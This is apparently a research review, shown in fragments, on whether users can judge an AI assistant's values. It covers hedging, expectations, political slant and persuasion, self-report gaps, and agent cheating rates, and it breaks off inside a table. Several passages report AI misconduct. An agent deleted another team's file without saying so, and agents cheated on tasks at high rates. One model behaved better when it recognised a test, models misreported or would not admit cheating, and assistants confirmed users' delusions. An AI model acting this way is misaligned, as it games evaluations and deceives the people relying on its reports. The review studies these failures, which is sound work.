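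None of these studies measured judgments of shared values. They are relevant because admitting uncertainty is part of being honest, and users who care about honesty may judge an assistant partly by how it expresses uncertainty. If people penalize cautious wording, an assistant that states its uncertainty may seem less capable than one that conceals it.

But wording can also be a good cue when it matches the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues measured each model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own answer. When they used hedged explanations for low confidence and firm ones for high confidence, people's estimates came closer to the model's confidence, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

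Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. It sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and hedges the rest. Confident wording then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 80/30, which raises the probability from 60% to 80%. A hedged answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model words all its answers confidently, or hedges all of them equally, its wording provides no information about which answers are right.

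So users have reason to value an assistant's caution only if it is more cautious when it is more likely to be wrong, and they can't assume that it is. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models distort certainty when they rewrite scientific findings, which can make a claim sound more or less certain when the evidence hasn't changed. A user would have to check some hedged answers and some confident ones to learn whether the hedged ones are wrong more often.

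### Expectations

Users can also form a view of an assistant before using it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first read a page describing either the model they would use or a stronger or weaker one from the same company, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

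Before the three tasks, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people whose model had been undersold rated it at 4.79. Afterward, the first group lowered their ratings and the second raised theirs. Morabito and colleagues write that the gap narrowed but did not close, though they report no statistical test of the remaining gap.

The gap is more striking because the oversold group used worse models on average. In this design, a company's best model can't be oversold and its weakest can't be undersold, so two-thirds of the oversold group used their company's weakest model and two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. If the oversold group still gave higher ratings at the end, they did so after working with worse models.

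The quality of the finished work, as graded by GPT-5, depended on the model people actually used, and the description had no detectable effect. Morabito and colleagues also found that changes in people's ratings were almost unrelated to the quality of their work. The standardized effects were −0.01 for ratings of usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for intelligence, and neither was significant. Whether the model had met people's expectations had much larger effects, of 0.47 and 0.50.

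Their conclusion from this, that users are "rating the pitch, not the product", goes too far. Someone who expects excellent work and gets it has no reason to change their rating, so quality can affect people's final opinions without predicting how those opinions change. The grades were also imprecise. GPT-5's scores correlated at only about .30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better, and this noise makes real relationships look weaker. The study better supports the narrower claim that a description affects people's opinions and a short period of use only partly corrects them.

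Expectations may also change what users see of an assistant. On the acronym task, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, mostly gave orders, and submitted text closer to the model's wording. The undersold group wrote longer messages and collaborated more. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the descriptions, but weaker models may also have needed more attempts to produce something usable. If the descriptions were responsible, two people with different expectations could get different evidence about the same assistant.

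The study measured perceptions of usefulness, ease of use and intelligence, so it doesn't show that descriptions change whether people think an AI shares their values. But Cheng and colleagues' experiment on personal conflicts suggests that expectations can affect moral judgments too. People trusted an adviser's morals more when they believed a person had written the reply, although the text was identical.

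Relying on a model's reputation can still be sensible. In Morabito and colleagues' study, the scores for reasoning and creativity on the description pages came from public rankings, and for a third of participants the description matched the model they used. An accurate description based on many people's experience may be better evidence than three short tasks. A description misleads users when it doesn't match the model, as the researchers arranged for the other two-thirds. Morabito and colleagues recommend that anyone who collects user ratings either hide which model people are using or measure what people expected of it. They warn that hiding the name works only if users can't recognize the model from its output.

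## Persuasion and hidden slant: can people tell which way an AI leans?

Experimenters can instruct a model to lean left or right and then ask users which way it leans. Because the experimenters already know the answer, they can test users' judgment of political slant more cleanly than their judgment of most other assistant behavior. Political slant is also relevant to shared values, since people who agree on the facts about the death penalty or a city budget may still disagree about whether mercy matters more than safety.

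### Advising the mayor

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, work with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure political topics. In another, they played a mayor dividing spare money among schools, welfare, public safety and veterans, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model.

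Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0 points. Both groups moved money toward priorities that their own party tends to rank lower.

The three versions of the model used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority, but emphasized different considerations. The conservative version focused on the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal version on equity and vulnerable residents. Each of these points is reasonable in itself, so a user could detect the slant only by noticing what the model left out.

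Afterward, 54% of the people who had used a slanted model said that it was probably or definitely biased. How strongly this suggests that people can detect slant depends on how many users of the neutral model said the same, but the researchers left those answers out of their analysis of detection. A yes would multiply the odds that a model was slanted by only 1.08 (54/50) if 50% of the neutral model's users also said yes, but by 5.4 if 10% did. And because the researchers asked whether the models were biased "in any way", a person could answer yes without knowing which way the model leaned.

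Fisher and colleagues found no sign that people who noticed bias were less influenced by it. This is weak evidence that noticing doesn't help, because the groups were small and the researchers didn't control who noticed. Some conversations may have been more one-sided than others, which would make the bias both easier to notice and more influential, and could hide a real benefit of noticing it.

The evidence that knowing about AI protects people is weaker than the paper suggests. On conservative topics, opinions shifted differently among Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people. But the researchers entered knowledge as a control variable, which shows whether knowledgeable people's opinions changed differently overall, not whether the slanted models had less effect on them.

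### Suggestions in mid-sentence

A slant may be harder to notice when the AI finishes a person's sentences than when it gives advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favored one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, those who used it were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and most did not notice its bias. Their answers to a later survey also shifted toward the assistant's side.

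Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. For example, when a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", the assistant suggested text saying it should be illegal because it is cruel and unusual punishment. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that users' opinions moved almost half a point toward the assistant's on a five-point scale. Even the opinions of people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted toward its position. Yet about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

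The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterward, but neither reduced the shift. This surprised Williams-Ceci, who told Neuroscience News (*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*) that both methods had helped people resist misinformation in earlier research. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, adds that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence.

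### When users know about the slant

Some experimenters have made the slant obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans chatbots that checked political headlines. One chatbot drew on left-leaning outlets such as MSNBC and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News. Users saw examples of these outlets in advance, and each citation carried a blue or red badge.

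Most people recognized which way the chatbots leaned. In the first of two experiments, liberals and conservatives placed the opposing chatbot further from their own politics than the one on their side, but the difference was moderate. If we pick one rating of each chatbot at random, the opposing chatbot is rated more distant 29 percentage points more often than the one on the user's side. Users may have had some reason to see the two as similar, because both consulted fact-checking sites where possible and usually gave the right verdict.

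Recognizing the lean hardly changed how much people believed the chatbots. On a five-point scale, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly called them true and fell by 0.96 when it wrongly called them false. Perceived political distance from the chatbot made a small difference for true headlines that were themselves politically distant from the user, and no detectable difference for false ones.

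Ignoring the slant was mostly sensible here, because a conservative who dismissed the left-leaning chatbot would have rejected verdicts that were right about nine times in ten. But people did care about the slant when they could choose which chatbot to use. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, which was slightly less accurate.

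Warning people that an AI is biased against their side can make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change their minds. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party and had seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. A vaguer warning about bias in no particular direction had significantly less effect.

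In the transcripts, people who received the strong warning wrote more and argued more instead of disengaging. This may explain the warning's effect. People in the writing experiments had no opponent to argue with, which may be one reason warnings failed there. But the warnings also differed in content, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning also changed what people believed about ChatGPT. Democrats became more likely to say that it leaned right, and Republicans that it leaned left. Since ChatGPT had the same instructions for both groups, at most one of these beliefs could be true. The warning made people harder to persuade but no better at judging which way the model leaned.

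A party label can also mislead people about a chatbot's position. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Most people identified its stance correctly, but they were less accurate when it disagreed with them, especially if it claimed to belong to their party. Its civil tone may have softened the disagreement, and people may also expect members of their party to share their views.

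### What ten thousand Americans saw

Commercial models don't come with a known slant, so Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge them. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes how 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of anonymized answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants saw two answers at a time and said which was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and in which direction.

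*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived most models as leaning left. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies studied, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. The perceived slant was about four times as large for OpenAI's models as for Google's.

A year later, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put the researchers' questions to newer models for the Washington Post and classified the arguments in each answer by hand. This gives a measure of behavior that doesn't depend on users' impressions:

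| | Perceived slant, 2025 | Arguments in the answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The most left-leaning | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers |
| xAI (Grok) | Second most left-leaning | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but left-only answers more often still |
| DeepSeek | Close to neutral | Almost as one-sided as OpenAI |
| Google (Gemini) | Close to neutral | Both sides in over 90% of answers |

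The measures agree about OpenAI and Google and disagree about DeepSeek. They roughly agree about Grok, which both the public and Schaul found to lean left on balance, even though Elon Musk promoted it as an "anti-woke" chatbot. The raters couldn't have relied on this reputation, because they didn't know which model wrote each answer. With only four companies and a year between the measurements, the comparison is at most suggestive. The measures may disagree about DeepSeek because its model changed, or because its earlier answers were one-sided in a way that readers missed.

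Schaul also limited answers to 30 words, while the 2025 study allowed longer ones. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a rerun of the test in which removing the limit substantially reduced the share of left-only answers, to 62%. Also removing the test's other special instructions reduced it to 34%. A model with room for only one argument has to choose a side, which may reveal the side it favors. But people who see ordinary, longer answers and perceive less slant than Schaul measured may be describing those answers correctly.

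Questionnaires are no better as a standard. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that models' answers to political questionnaires partly reflect a guess about who is asking. If so, a model can lean one way in an audit and another with a particular user, as chatbots that adapt to their users' politics do. So when a user's impression differs from an audit's result, the user isn't necessarily wrong.

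### Whose neutral?

Republicans perceived more left-wing slant than Democrats did. Part of the disagreement may be about where the neutral point lies, which would not stop either group from judging how models differ. Suppose model A is at −3 and model B at −1 on a scale where negative numbers mean left. If Democrats perceive every answer as one point further right than it is, and Republicans as one point further left, Democrats will place the models at −2 and 0, and Republicans at −4 and −2. They disagree about whether B is neutral, but both correctly place A two points to the left of B. A company could therefore use either group's ratings to find out whether a new version had shifted left or right.

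The ratings can't show which model should count as neutral. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that contested political questions have no correct answer to serve as a standard, and that a model's default position should follow the judgment of the American public rather than that of governments or technology executives. This would be more legitimate than the current practice of companies grading their own models. But an average of public opinion depends on whose opinions are included. The same answer about health care could count as neutral in one country and radical in another, and a view held by few people would always look slanted.

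Hall accepts that some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant. In the experiment with economic misconceptions, a truthful model lost influence when people thought it was partisan. A developer who tried only to keep the model from seeming partisan might have made it stop correcting those misconceptions.

A model's distance from a user's position matters more than its distance from the average position when judging whether it shares that user's values. A model that everyone sees as neutral may not share anyone's ranking of liberty and equality.

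Still, most people don't seem to want an assistant that takes their side on politics, at least when they read answers to somebody else's question. According to Hall, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest in quality. Partisans rated answers that favored their side higher than their opponents did, but lower than unslanted ones. This is more encouraging than the ratings of sycophantic chatbots, though the raters here compared answers side by side and had not expressed an opinion for the model to contradict.

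It is less clear what made an answer seem neutral. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people perceived less slant and trusted the answers more. Harrison reports that these answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". At least one also had more substance. It gave strong arguments for both sides of the death penalty debate, whereas a slanted answer left out victims' families and deterrence. Researchers could test whether wording or substance matters by adding the cautious words to a one-sided answer and removing them from a balanced one. If people then rated the one-sided answer as more neutral, they would be responding to the wording.

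### What makes a model persuasive

Slant that people overlook matters more if the model is persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Further training aimed at persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. For example, a 51% increase would raise a 6-point shift in opinion on a 100-point scale to about 9 points.

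Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the person mattered less. A model can therefore persuade a user without much information about their values, so a user who is persuaded can't conclude from that alone that the model understands them.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gains to models' ability to find and use information quickly. They also checked 466,769 claims that the models made, and found that the methods that increased persuasion systematically reduced accuracy. The false claims were not necessarily the persuasive ones, since a model that makes more factual claims per reply may also get more of them wrong. Either way, a reply full of specific claims can seem well informed while being less accurate.

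Models have become more persuasive since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than any of these groups.

### Agreement that comes after the conversation

Persuasion complicates the question of whether users judge shared values accurately, because an AI can make their judgments true by changing their views. Suppose a Republican mayor wants to spend 20% of the spare money on schools, and a liberal model recommends 30%. After a long discussion, the mayor settles on 28%. The mayor can now truthfully say that the model nearly shares their priorities, but the gap shrank from ten points to two only because the mayor's position changed.

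One conversation may not have a lasting effect. The effects Kim and colleagues found on people's feelings about the two parties had mostly disappeared a month later, and the shift toward personal interests that Rahman and colleagues measured had almost gone by the next task. But people who use an assistant regularly may talk to it again before the effect wears off. Suppose that each conversation closes a fraction λ of the gap between the user's current view and the model's, and that a fraction δ of the accumulated change fades before the next one. Let p be how far the user has moved toward the model's view just after a conversation, as a share of the original gap. By the next conversation, (1 − δ)p remains, and the conversation then closes λ of what is left. Once the cycle settles down,

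p = (1 − δ)p + λ(1 − (1 − δ)p)

which gives

p = λ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 − λ))

If each conversation closes 20% of the gap between a user's view and the model's, and half of the accumulated change fades before the next one, the user's view will eventually be 0.2/0.6, or one third, of the way to the model's after each conversation and one sixth of the way before the next. If nothing fades, the two views eventually converge. Real influence is surely less regular, and people also hear from friends, newspapers and other models. The calculation only shows that temporary effects can keep a regular user's views closer to the model's than they would otherwise be.

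A person in this position who says "it shares my values" may be right about the present. But their judgment is poor evidence that anyone designed or adjusted the model to suit them, since a model with quite different values could have persuaded them toward its own. It is also weak evidence about topics they haven't discussed with the model, where the original gap may remain.

Persuasion doesn't always corrupt the user's judgment. Someone who gives up a belief about tax cuts after hearing good evidence has learned something, and the resulting agreement is worth having. It's different if the model won agreement by leaving out half the considerations, as the slanted models did with the mayors' budgets. The user's sense of agreement could be equally strong in both cases.

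Researchers can separate prior agreement from agreement that the model produced if they measure people's priorities before the first conversation. They could have people divide a budget, discuss it with a liberal or a conservative model, divide it again and then fill in the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. If the scores tracked how close the model's budget was to the person's second budget, but not to their first, people would be judging how much they agreed with the model after the conversation. Researchers who asked about priorities only at the end would wrongly conclude that the model had shared those priorities from the start.

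## What a model says about its values and what it does out of sight

People who judge an assistant from conversation usually use what it says to infer what it would choose, and use the choices they have seen to infer how it will behave in situations they haven't. The teacher whose assistant refused the thesis extension made both inferences.

### Personality tests for models

The simplest way to get a model's account of itself is to give it a questionnaire. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two questionnaires made for people. One covered the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the other self-control. The models then did tasks that psychologists have linked to these traits in people. A card game measured risk-taking, a word-matching task measured stereotyping, and factual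 questions measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had each model answer moral dilemmas, then asked again after adding a user's contrary opinion.

About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Chance alone usually produces about 5%, so the models' answers contained some information about their behavior. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that research on people would suggest. Someone who interpreted a model's self-description as they would a person's would have predicted the wrong direction for about half of these links.

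Larger models did somewhat better. Of all the links, 82% ran in the expected direction for Qwen3-235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the Qwen3-235B figure was clearly better than chance.

Han and colleagues analyzed each model separately, across 27 runs that differed in default instructions and randomness. A model's self-description changes little between such runs. The study is therefore weaker evidence on whether a model that calls itself cautious acts more cautiously than one that doesn't, which is the comparison most users care about.

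The researchers also used lists of adjectives to give models an agreeable personality. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but the effect on how often they gave in to the user's opinion was small and inconsistent. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, a model with a sycophantic persona almost always gave in, but its instructions specified how to act, such as never contradicting the user. Models seem to follow instructions about how to act more reliably than they act in line with descriptions of their character, including their own descriptions of themselves.

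### A questionnaire about what models actually do

Human personality traits may be the wrong terms for describing a language model. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about behavior in which models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Their answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness (refusing and being cautious), boldness and verbosity.

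To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday requests. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how well the people's ratings of each model correlated with its self-description and with the language models' ratings.

| | Self-description and people's ratings | Language models' and people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
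| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the low correlations in the left column, because a perfect self-description would still have correlated with the ratings at about .55 or more. Guardedness is the clearest example. People and language models agreed most about which models were guarded, but the models' self-descriptions didn't predict those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

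Verbosity was the partial exception, but with only 25 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to .70. Self-described verbosity also had little relation to how many words a model wrote (r = .12). Contreras suggests that training may push models to describe themselves as careful, whether or not they are, but put less pressure on how they describe their verbosity.

The models' self-descriptions also depended on how Contreras asked. Some items were statements to agree or disagree with, and others described a situation and offered four responses. When both kinds covered the same behavior, the 25 models' rankings on one were unrelated to their rankings on the other (average r = −.07). A user who asks an assistant about its values in two ways may therefore get two different accounts, each consistent from day to day.

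Asking another AI to check a model's self-description may not help either. Models' self-described responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings by language models but at only .18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons. If it holds up, an AI judge may agree with a model's self-description partly because both have learned similar ideas of what a good assistant is like.

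### Altruism in words and in choices

Altruism is closer to what a user means by shared values than verbosity or guardedness, which are traits of manner more than values. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) had each of 24 models rate itself on 15 statements about altruism, then choose repeatedly between helping oneself and helping others. One choice was whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. In a pilot version that also offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time.

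On average, the models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time and rated their own altruism at 77.5%. Andric concludes that they overestimate their altruism by about 12 points and calls this a "virtue signaling gap". But the two percentages measure different things. The 77.5% is an average answer of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, rescaled to 0–100. A model that somewhat agrees that it is generous has not predicted how often it will tell a friend to give away $100, so the gap doesn't show that it overestimated its altruism. The size of the gap also depends on how extreme the choices are, and a test with easier sacrifices could have made the same models seem to underestimate their altruism.

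The correlation avoids this problem because it depends only on whether models that rate themselves higher also choose altruistically more often. It was .36, which would make self-ratings a weak but useful guide. But with 24 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −.04 to .66, so the result is also compatible with no relationship. Mistral Large rated its altruism highest, at 92%, and chose altruistically 73% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81% and chose altruistically most often, 85% of the time. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89% but chose altruistically only 56% of the time.

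The choices are an imperfect measure of altruism too. The models were advising a friend, so they gave nothing up themselves. In one scenario, the choice was whether the friend should swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and an adviser who cares about both people might well say to wait.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, matched models' statements to their choices more closely. They asked models how strongly they held a particular value in a particular setting, defined by a culture and a social topic such as health or politics, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The dataset contains about 14,800 such actions, covering 12 cultures and 11 topics. Models often chose in line with what they had said, but how often varied considerably between models and settings. Stated values are therefore more useful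 when they concern the case at hand, though a user can't tell from the statement alone whether the model will act on it.

Models also give unreliable accounts of what they have already done. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to cheating on a task when asked afterward, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the task allowed.

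### How people generalize from what they have seen

A sensible user might ignore what an assistant says about itself and go by what it has done, but they would still have to decide which new situations resemble the old ones. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this step in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, though for correct answers rather than values. They defined a *human generalization function*, which describes how seeing a model get some questions right or wrong affects what a person believes about its answers to others. They collected 19,000 examples of people making such inferences across 79 kinds of tasks.

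People generalized in consistent ways that the researchers could predict from the text of the questions, but the models did not always perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Those models are now obsolete, but the mechanism doesn't depend on any particular model.

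Suppose a user has 100 tasks and delegates those they expect an assistant to do correctly. The weaker assistant can do 60 of the tasks, and its strengths are easy to predict, so the user delegates 50 and it gets 48 right. The stronger one can do 80, but its failures are hard to predict, so the user delegates 90 and it gets 74 right. If each correct task gains 1 point and each mistake loses c points, the weaker assistant scores 48 − 2c and the stronger one 74 − 16c. The weaker one is the better choice when a mistake loses more than about 1.9 times what a correct task gains.

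The same can happen with values. An assistant that shares more of its user's values overall may still do more harm if the user can't easily predict where it departs from them, because the user will delegate the wrong tasks. Deleting a file or refusing to help a student in distress can easily do more harm than handling an email well does good.

People may be especially likely to generalize wrongly about an AI's values because they learned from other people which traits go together. Someone who is patient and conscientious, for example, probably also has self-control. Han and colleagues found that after the training that turns models into assistants, their self-descriptions follow much the same pattern. Models that described themselves as more conscientious also reported more self-control. An assistant can therefore seem like a familiar sort of person, and the user will assume it has the other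 traits such a person would have. The weak links between models' self-descriptions and their behavior suggest that it may not have them.

A version of this study for values would show participants an assistant's choices in several dilemmas and ask them to predict its choices in others. The new dilemmas should include many in which the assistant and the participant choose differently. Otherwise participants could score well by assuming the assistant would choose as they would, and that assumption fails exactly when they are wrong to think it shares their values.

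### Cheating on the job

Some conduct never comes up in ordinary conversation. When an assistant works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with access to files and programs, it can take a shortcut that makes the task look finished, which developers call *reward hacking*. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

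Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent whose task was to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The user would have seen the freed space and might have been pleased.

Almost everyone who delegates a task wants the agent to do it as described and to report any damage, so differences between users' values matter little here. An agent that cheats often acts against what nearly all its users want.

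The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. The 4.1% rate for Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but uncertainty of that size can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

### Cheating rates and user votes

If people's impressions of a model were a reliable guide to how it behaves out of sight, they should prefer models that cheat less. Arena, a public website, allows a rough check. Visitors compare answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the one they prefer, and Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the scores for 16 to 22 November, both overall and for building web pages. The overall score for Gemini 3.8 Flash is a preliminary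 one from the summary for the first week of September. The scores of other models listed in both summaries changed by no more than four points.

| | Cheating rate | Votes, overall | Votes, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – | 1766 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | – | 1754 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1506 | 1819 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1503 | 1824 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1513 | 1765 |
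| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 1490 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1494 | – |

In the overall scores, the two models that cheated most are also the two that voters liked least. But the differences in votes are tiny. A lead of d points means that the higher-scoring model should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the votes between the two, leaving ties aside. Gemini 4 Neon leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 19 points, so it should win about 53% of the time. It cheats about one-eighth as often. In early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked eighth overall, so a person choosing an assistant by popularity would have had no warning.

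The scores for web pages show even less of a connection. The two OpenAI models cheated least, but they ranked third and last among the five models with a web page score. Rankings can be compared across Arena lists, but scores can't. With five models in each column, the true relationship could be moderately positive or negative.

The two measures also cover very different things. Voters chose the better answer and weren't asked about honesty or shared values. They never had the chance to see an agent delete another team's file, so their votes don't show that they overlooked or excused it. The models also ran at various settings that control how much they reason before answering, and Gray Swan may have used different ones. General improvement could also make a model both better behaved and more popular, even if voters weren't judging its conduct. Google's Neon, for example, cheats less than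 the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash and gets more votes, but voters may simply have noticed that its answers were better. The comparison supports only the narrow conclusion that models can be similarly popular in conversation and still behave very differently elsewhere.

### When the model can tell it is a test

Cheating rates measured in tests may not match how often models cheat when nobody is measuring. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a test environment that tempts agents to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

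This was a few days' work that peralice calls very tentative, and the added line may have worked as a hint about what the user wanted instead of a warning that someone was watching. Still, the possible error is large. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of the runs that it identifies as tests and 34% of all others, and that it identifies 80% of tests. Its measured rate would be

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%

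or a little over a third of its rate in ordinary use. Two models with the same measured rate could behave quite differently at work if one of them were better at spotting tests.

The post also shows that a model's account of its work can mislead even someone looking for cheating. An automatic grader had flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, but peralice at first suspected that the grader was faulty because of what the model had written about them. A closer look at the code showed that it used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and that the difference mattered. A user who read only the model's report would have had no reason to check the code.

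## Thumbs-up ratings in Claude and ChatGPT

Claude and ChatGPT users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons while using the assistant for their own work, health or relationships, whereas Arena voters compare anonymous models. The thumbs ratings measure approval rather than perceived shared values, but they come from ordinary use. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have compared such ratings with what happened in the conversations. OpenAI has described what went wrong when it used them to train ChatGPT.

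### Conversations that could lead users astray

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether conversations with Claude could pull people away from their own values. They consider people disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about a situation, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position. The teacher whose assistant refused the thesis extension had the third problem, an action taken for them that went against their values.

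A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to lead to one of these outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, a moderate rating could mean that Claude had supported a user's questionable belief, and a severe rating could mean that it had confirmed a delusion. For value judgments and actions, the rating depended mainly on how much the user had left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude.

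Severe potential was rare in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

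In some of the severe cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to people who thought that someone was spying on them. In others, it called users' partners toxic or narcissistic, or wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for these answers and rarely objected to them.

### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions.

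The paper shows these differences in a chart without stating the figures, but they can't be very large because the overall thumbs-up rate was so high. Even if users had approved of every conversation with such potential, a thumbs-up would multiply the odds that a conversation had it by only about 1.3. A single thumbs-up is therefore weak evidence of such potential, but treating it as a sign of safety would be slightly worse than ignoring it.

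The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become "actualized", such as a user reporting that they had acted on Claude's advice. The table gives the results for each kind. The severe rates for value judgments and actions come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
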